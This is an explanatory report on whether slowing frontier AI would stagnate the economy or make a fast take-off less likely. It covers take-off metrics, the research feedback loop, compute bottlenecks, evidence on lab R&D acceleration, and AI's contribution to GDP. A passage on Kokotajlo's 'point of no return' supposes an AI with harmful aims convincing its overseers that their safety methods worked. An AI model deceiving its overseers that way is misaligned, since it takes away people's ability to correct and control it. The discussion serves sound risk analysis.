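# Would slowing AI development stagnate the economy or reduce the chance of a fast take-off to superintelligence?

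## What does it mean to slow AI, and what would count as a fast take-off?

AI companies improve their most capable models about as fast as money, chips and talent allow. These models, including unreleased ones, make up the frontier. Slowing AI means improving them more slowly than companies could, or pausing improvement for a while. Supporters of slowing mostly fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. AI already does part of the research that improves AI, and if it came to do all of it, progress could speed up sharply. The take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A fast take-off lasts months or a year or two, too short for governments and safety researchers to respond in the usual way. Opponents of slowing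 say it would delay economic growth and medical advances.

Slowing AI development could stagnate the economy, make a fast take-off less likely, do both, or do neither. Stagnation here means that growth in output per person would stay near zero for years, which is a much stronger claim than that growth would be lower than it might have been.

| | Slowing makes a fast take-off less likely | Slowing does not make it less likely |
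|---|---|---|
| Slowing stagnates the economy | A true trade-off. Governments must decide how much growth a lower risk is worth, and look for the cheapest kind of slowdown. | Slowing is a mistake: people pay heavily and get no protection from a fast take-off. |
| Slowing does not stagnate the economy | Slowing is fairly cheap insurance, and the argument moves to how to do it. | Stagnation is no reason to refuse and take-off is no reason to agree. Effort should go to safety measures that work at any speed. |

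Real cases will be less clear-cut than those in the table. A slowdown could reduce growth considerably without bringing the economy close to stagnation, which would leave a smaller trade-off. It could also make a fast take-off more likely, if unused chips and ideas accumulated during the slowdown and developers then used them all at once.

Some writers doubt that caution and speed conflict. Rao (2026) writes in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argues that a technology optimist's worst case is a crackdown that comes close to nationalising the industry, and that politicians are most likely to order one if AI far outruns their ability to cope. Slower frontier development might prevent such a crackdown. This is a guess about how politicians would react, and there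 is no economic evidence on it yet.

### Where the compute goes

The effects of slowing AI depend largely on which activity people slow. A frontier company divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among three activities. The first is inference, which means running a finished model for customers, for example to answer a question or write a program. Most of the economic benefit people get from AI today comes through inference. The second is capability research, which includes experiments with new methods and the long training run that produces the next model. The third is safety research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and working out why they misbehave.

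Outsiders have only a rough idea of how computing power is divided between capability research and safety research. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, covers research, training and inference but does not list safety separately. A separate figure would be hard to produce because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may serve both safety and sales. A rule that moved chips from capability research to safety research would still need somebody to decide which experiments count as safety research.

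Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company at the frontier must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, while a company further back can copy the ideas that worked. A rule that covered only giant training runs would therefore leave most research compute unrestricted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget.

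Companies can also move chips between uses. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its compute from research to inference, and Leicht notes that this drew a lot of interest from people who want frontier AI to advance more slowly. Such a shift would slow research while giving customers more AI to use, at least for a time, which suggests that a slowdown need not hurt the economy. Leicht also thinks companies could game limits on research compute fairly easily.

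### Four things people call slowing

A pause stops work on improving frontier capabilities for a set time. Customers keep the models they already have, so the economy forgoes improvements but loses none of its present tools. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development immediately, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position.

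Pacing means continuing AI research at less than full speed. Its best-known advocate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Leicht distinguishes three ways to do it: giving developers fewer resources such as compute, requiring them to meet a safety standard before they go further, or capping how much progress they may make at a time.

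Even a slowed pace of AI development might be faster than today's. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an employees' letter in favour of pacing and has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This makes sense only to someone who expects AI research to accelerate a great deal. If AI goes on improving faster than it does now, pacing would mean giving up part of a future boom, with little risk of stagnation.

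Limits on deployment restrict who may use a finished model, or for what, so they affect customers first. Research inside the company can continue. A government could ban every new AI product and barely change the speed of take-off. A company might even use the idle chips for research, though the lost revenue would eventually shrink its research budget. The blunt measures that Leicht expects from frightened policymakers include a ban on deploying new models and an order to devote all compute to outside customers. Both would be called "slowing AI", but the first could free compute for internal research, while the second would take it away.

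AI may also slow without anybody deciding that it should, because investors lose confidence or borrowing becomes expensive. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts a general fall in funding as slowing, along with moving effort away from risky work and halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident that they are safe. Less investment is the least selective of the four kinds of slowing. It cuts customer service, capability research and safety research together, so a slump in AI investment would be a poor guide to the cost of a speed limit on research.

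### Two clocks for take-off

The best-known test for the speed of take-off is based on world economic output. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in an essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one grows at 100%. Even a slow take-off would therefore involve much faster growth than the more familiar 3% a year, at which doubling takes over two decades. Christiano expected a slow take-off because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody would build it first, and it would already transform the economy.

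Economic growth has mostly sped up gradually, as far as anyone can measure. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output since 10,000 BC for cases where output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, a period with thin records. One seems to coincide with the start of farming. The industrial revolution was a slow take-off by this standard.

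*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that take-off could be fast by Christiano's test even if AI advances steadily, because AI may have little effect on total output until it is about to transform the economy. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and human output stays at 1. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, and the total from about 1 to 2. With a little ordinary growth added, that completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling starts. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. AI has then added only 12.5% to total output over the previous four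 years, far short of a doubling, so take-off counts as fast.

Christiano accepted much of this in reply, judging that AI's output was then growing more than threefold a year. Christiano raised the estimated chance of a fast take-off from 30% to between 40% and 50%, most of it on cases close to the boundary. The estimate went no higher, mainly because people and AI complement each other and because computers and other capital take time to build.

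The other clock measures what AI can do. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, starts it at the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. Research also requires choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean, a skill the forecasters call research taste. AI must match the best human researchers at this too before it can do the whole job. Take-off on this clock is the time from the Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as a further step, reached when AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

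All of this could happen inside one company before it sold anything, so the capability clock is the more relevant one for safety. It is also harder to measure. No statistical office publishes it, and the AI Futures Project describes its step from research ability to general ability as very rough. Definitions of "fast" also vary. These forecasters call a one-year take-off fast, but it is only moderate on the scale of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who, according to AI Impacts, reserved "fast" for take-offs lasting minutes to days.

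Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that anyone who waits for GDP growth to speed up may wait too long. In his view, the event that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The AI capabilities that speed up the world economy may differ from those that could cause the point of no return, and may take more or less time to have their effect. The two events could therefore be years apart, and Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first. To raise world output, people have to design products, build factories and displace established firms, but an AI system with harmful aims might only need to convince the people in charge that their safety methods had worked. A government might also keep its strongest AI to itself, and that AI would hardly show up in output figures.

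Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output sped up only around 1850. One critic replied that Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, several times the usual rate in earlier millennia, so an attentive observer would have noticed something well before 1850. Kokotajlo conceded that the parallel supported his case less than it had seemed to.

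The argument about delays seems right, and it doesn't depend on the parallel. A country could be a year away from superintelligence with no AI boom in its output figures. AI could also add a great deal to output through ordinary adoption without a take-off being near. Economic data can help settle what a slowdown would cost, but they are poor evidence about how near a take-off is.

### How the debate reached its present form

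In December 2022, even people who feared extinction from AI tended to dismiss the idea of slowing it. Grace collected their arguments that careful developers would lose an arms race to reckless ones, that worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and that a delay might only postpone disaster by a few years. Some thought faster progress was safer because it would be smoother.

The idea reached the newspapers three months later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, supported it, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. TIME reported that year that some critics on the left said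 talk of an apocalypse distracted people from harm AI companies were already doing. No pause followed. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

The next letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for less. In it, employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to pace automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that the world may need the option to gain time, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch on 28 July (Stan, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026). By 19 September its own page listed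 1,386, the latest figure available. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever warned in a comment that a bad implementation could make things worse.

In a company statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was by then talking about the "need" to slow down.

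In September several company heads went from wanting the option to slow AI development to wanting to slow it. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because AI was helping to build AI, and he proposed measures ranging from outside evaluators inside each company to agreements between governments. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported the sudden run of such calls and China's reaction, which was to call the idea a "Cold War tactic". TIME published an opposing essay the same month, Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026).

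Advocates of slowing also disagree among themselves. Leicht, who expects governments to try pacing soon, complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice. In a second essay, at the end of November, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replied the next day that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without an international agreement.

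## How fast would take-off be if nobody slowed down?

Slowing AI is worth more if take-off would otherwise be short. Governments and safety researchers could respond to a twenty-year take-off without a slowdown, so stretching it gains little, but doubling a six-month take-off could matter a great deal. A simple model of AI research can give either length, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

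### The feedback loop

The loop starts when researchers find a better way to train or run a model. The same chips can then run a more capable model, or more copies of the old one. The company uses them for AI research, and the next improvement comes sooner than it would have with people alone. If progress keeps accelerating this way without more hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

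Machines that can design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine was more intelligent than any person. Researchers use up the easy improvements first, so better AI researchers working on harder problems could still make slower progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that human judgement, data or compute could run short.

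Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software quality is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also lets the same chips do AI research twice as fast, so the new doubling takes only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

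The table shows how long different improvements would take. Software quality has recently tripled about every year, or doubled every seven and a half months. The table assumes, only for illustration, that it improves ten times as fast at the moment AI takes over all the research, so the first doubling takes 23 days.

| r | 32 times better | 1,000 times better | 100,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
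| 0.7 | 7.5 months | 3.4 years | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 12.6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.0 months | 4.8 months | 5.9 months |

The value of r has an enormous effect on how long large improvements take, but small ones depend more on the initial jump in speed. Even at r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times better in under eight months. Take-off could therefore be fast even if the feedback loop is already weakening, provided that superintelligence needs only a modest improvement on AI that matches human researchers, but nobody knows how big an improvement it needs.

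### How good are the estimates of r?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort, a method that is valid when progress has been steady. They assume that software quality and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of about 1, on the dividing line.

Estimates of r are very sensitive to small changes in the data. Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates of yearly software progress, which range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all stages of development combined. If research effort tripled each year, those figures imply an r from 0.4 to 2.1. Research effort is also uncertain, with staff numbers at leading companies growing two- to threefold a year. If total effort had only doubled each year, threefold yearly software progress would imply an r of 1.6. Tom Davidson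 and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

A deeper problem is that software and hardware improved together. Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. But some new methods may work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress in the main phase of training has been 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm brings no improvement until a company has enough compute to use it. An r measured while compute was growing quickly would then be too high to apply to a take-off on a fixed stock of chips.

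The returns to research may also fall as take-off proceeds. AI is likely to be best at the parts of research where it can easily check its own results, such as making code run faster. But if a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI could make such improvements quickly and then make little progress on the rest, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

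The formula for r also assumes that better software adds to research labour one for one. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how much a slightly better model helps research. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is about the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

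To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, so the true figure is probably lower still. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though the gain per point has been rising.

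That calculation treats capability as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates cheaper AI labour from AI that can do new kinds of work. In its model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, some of which people must still do. Each tenfold increase in the number of AI researchers then helps less than the last, because the human tasks limit the pace of research, until AI can do those tasks too.

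### Research speed and compute

A simple equation separates the effect of better AI from the effect of more chips:

research speed = (productivity of the current model) × (research compute)^(research elasticity)

The research elasticity measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. At 0.5, a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, and one that loses half its compute keeps 71% of its speed. The feedback loop arises because each better model lets a company do more research with the same chips. If a company lost half its research compute but got a model that doubled the research it could do with a given amount of compute, it would still go 1.4 times as fast as before.

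An elasticity of 0.5 is a convenient assumption that nobody has properly tested. It fits the case where researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter about equally. As AI takes over the labour, chips will run the researchers as well as the experiments, which should raise the elasticity. But researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which lowers it. The elasticity may also change during take-off, and the main objection to a software intelligence explosion is about that change.

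### Could a shortage of compute stop the loop?

The objection is that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could design better experiments, but as ideas got harder to find, each discovery would take more experiments and progress would slow.

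How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace missing experiments. If research labour and compute are substitutes, a company can make up for scarce chips with more or cleverer AI researchers. If they are complements, each needs the other, so a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of progress. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with a parameter, ρ, which is negative for complements. In that case, if labour and compute carry equal weight and compute is fixed, unlimited research labour can speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ).

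Economists have estimated ρ for labour and capital in other industries. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI software progress to six times today's speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of economic estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. If the maximum were 2, the tenfold jump in the table above would be impossible.

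Forethought argues that these figures exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. Economists typically estimated ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas a take-off could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Firms also tend to get round bottlenecks eventually by reorganising how they work, which automated researchers might do in days or weeks.

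Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that those will still need a lot of compute. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so companies could run fewer such experiments, yet software progress did not slow. This is the best argument on Forethought's side because it rests on past evidence. It isn't conclusive, since research staff grew quickly over the same years and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

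A weaker argument is that a maximum speed below ten times today's seems implausible, because unlimited talent could run smaller experiments and stop bad ones early. Forethought uses this to place ρ between −0.2 and 0. But the maximum speed is the point in dispute, and Forethought admits that a sceptic can simply accept a low one.

If ρ is in that range, the shortage matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite the bottleneck, at 10–40%. It counts a take-off as an explosion only if effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more chips. A take-off could be much slower than that and still be too fast for governments to keep up with.

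Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two statistical models to data on research labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour came out as substitutes in the first, but as complements in the second, which accounted for frontier experiments growing as AI models grow. The data therefore support either side, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

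More years of the same kind of data may not settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers or twice the chips. The companies could complete this survey within weeks.

### What the companies' own research shows

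The most direct evidence on the loop so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

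The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Almost any of these figures would mean real acceleration, but forecasts based on 1.3 would be very different from those based on 3.

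Test scores can start rising faster without AI being the cause. Epoch AI's earlier investigation, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress without any feedback loop. METR thinks causes other than AI probably helped in late 2025 too. It attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

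Outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted details of the bottlenecks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

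If AI progress is now twice as fast, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. AI capabilities depend on software and training compute, and only software progress has sped up, so it must be at least two to three times as fast as before. Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments has not jumped, research labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

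Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she stresses that the result is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report that their own speed-up is about twelvefold. If the tenfold figure is right, ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress, so scarce compute is already cancelling most of the benefit. This supports the sceptics, although doubling progress with only partly automated research is still a large gain.

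In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In a second report under the same title in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their ability was very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than these figures do, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

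Anthropic instead measured how much of its research AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of automation, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, explains how the company built the index. Staff drew about 15,000 research tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was.

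By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely on its own. An obvious weakness of the measure is that Claude rated its own role. Leading 26% of tasks also doesn't mean contributing 26% of progress. If every task took equally long and the 26% took people no time at all, research would go only 1.35 times as fast until AI sped up the other 74%.

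The three sets of figures move in the same direction, and the rises from February to August and from March to October were steep. But none of them shows that the loop can sustain itself. If research doubles in speed as AI takes over the easier tasks, that could be the start of an explosion, or the speed-up could end when only the hard tasks are left. To find out which, METR or a similar group would need to measure whether the gain from each new model keeps growing.

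### What forecasters expect

Cotra's extrapolation is the most dramatic, pointing to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Both call the extrapolation naive, because it projects one company's recent gains on tests that its models have begun to max out and assumes that nothing slows progress. Still, the evidence surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

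Other forecasts use more elaborate models. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder, which marks the start of take-off on the capability clock, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The update came out well before METR's assessment, and taking that into account would probably make the date earlier.

Such dates are less certain than they look. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model because changing one of its 33 parameters can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the length of the tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially. METR's model has eight parameters and is easier to understand, but it dates from February and so leaves out most of this year's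 acceleration.

How long take-off would last is a separate question from when it would start. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. These odds depend on the same shaky estimates of r, so they are best treated as informed guesses. Still, they suggest that a take-off of a year or two is a central possibility, and that a jump to superintelligence within weeks is much less likely.

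Some experts expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, a sceptical forecast by the standards of the field. Yet in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil still gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years later. A slowdown is meant to prevent that outcome.

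The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that even very capable AI will transform the economy quickly. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that people and institutions are the main bottleneck, because much of the economy consists of organisations that change slowly, such as hospitals, universities and government offices. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. His argument is a good reason to expect a slow take-off as measured by world output, but a much weaker reason to expect AI companies to be slow to automate their own research.

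Slow adoption could still hold back research eventually, because it leaves AI companies with less revenue to spend on compute. For now, though, investors fund much of the frontier companies' spending because of what they expect AI to earn later. Slow adoption will do little to delay take-off as long as investors are willing to wait for returns.

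## Would a slowdown cause a recession now?

Investors pay for much of frontier AI, and their money also supports the wider American economy, so a slowdown that frightened them could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The danger over the next year or two would be a recession, a broad fall in output that lasts more than a few months. That is a smaller harm than stagnation, because economies usually recover from it. AI's share of growth is a poor guide to what the economy would lose without it, so news reports that credit AI with half or more of recent growth don't show that a recession is likely.

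### Where the headline figures come from

In October 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that many economists credited the AI boom with more than half of America's 1.6% growth in the first half of that year. Fortune (2025) reported a higher estimate from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of growth in those months to investment in information-processing equipment and software. More recent estimates vary widely. In August, PYMNTS (2026) reported that AI was responsible for a third of US growth, and the investment firm Apollo has since put the share at 65%. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* estimates that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's total growth of about 2% across three quarters.

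Statisticians calculate a spending category's contribution to GDP growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate. A category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% in a year therefore adds one percentage point. If the whole economy grows by 2%, that category accounts for half of the growth. Furman's 92% figure came from spending equal to only about 4% of GDP.

Data centres and the equipment inside them account for about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reported that Federal Reserve researchers had put AI-related spending at roughly 20% of GDP. But the note behind that report, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), estimated contributions to GDP growth, not shares of GDP.

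AI investment also adds to growth only while it rises. If companies kept spending $840 billion a year, its contribution to growth would fall to zero, even though they would be building as much as before. This may happen without any slowdown in AI development. In October, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs expected the boost to fade.

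### Why the loss would be smaller than the share

GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $90 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $10 million. Soto and colleagues warn that counting AI investment without subtracting imports overestimates its contribution to GDP. In their estimate, the net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes jumped and offset much of the investment.

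The economist Menzie Chinn made a similar calculation for the third quarter of 2026 in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The calculation leaves out data-centre construction, which is mostly domestic. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) suggests that the boom may matter more to the economy than GDP figures imply. But subtracting imports is right when judging whether a slowdown would cause an American recession, because foreign factories would lose much of the business.

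Some of the workers and money now going into AI would also find other uses. Furman suggested in 2025 that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably be lower, and that extra growth in other industries might make up about half the loss. Since then, the rest of the economy has shown signs of a squeeze. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%. The IMF (2026) describes a "two-speed expansion" in which construction, manufacturing and other industries sensitive to interest rates have fallen behind.

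AI is only one cause of that squeeze. The Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve minutes in which most policymakers described scenarios where AI demand, conflict in the Middle East or tariffs kept inflation high. If AI demand fell, the Fed would have more room to lower interest rates, which would help housebuilders and manufacturers. The help would take time because, although an electrician can move from a data centre to a housing project fairly quickly, a company needs months or years to plan and build a factory.

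Little of today's growth seems to come from people using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had small effects on productivity and jobs so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly has other causes. Much larger gains may come later, but a recession in the next year or two would depend mainly on construction, share prices and credit.

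### Furman's simulation

A better way to measure AI's importance is to compare the actual economy with one that had no AI boom. Furman did this in November 2026 with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. He first adjusted the equations to reproduce recent history exactly, then changed one input and solved the model again. The difference between the two results is the estimated effect of the change. Anthropic's Claude ran the simulations under his direction.

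The model's input was the amount by which spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, with imports making up close to 90% of the spending on computers but only about 10% of the spending on construction. He also assumed that the Fed would adjust interest rates gradually in response to inflation and spare capacity. People in the model base their expectations on past patterns in the data, not on guesses about what AI will be able to do.

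The buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3%. That is close to the quarter of the extra spending that was domestic, so in this simulation the knock-on benefits and the drag from higher interest rates roughly cancelled out. When Furman added the rise in AI share prices, which makes households wealthier and more willing to spend, the total effect doubled to about 0.6%.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
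|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 percentage point |
| Buildout and stock gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 percentage point |
| Buildout alone, steady at 1.6% of GDP, by end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 percentage point |
| Buildout alone, growing by another 0.5% of GDP a year, by end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 percentage point |

With the stock gains included, the Fed's interest rate was about 0.35 percentage points higher than it would have been without the boom. If all of the 0.6% came in about two years after mid-2024, AI added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Apollo's accounting gives 1.3 points in nine months.

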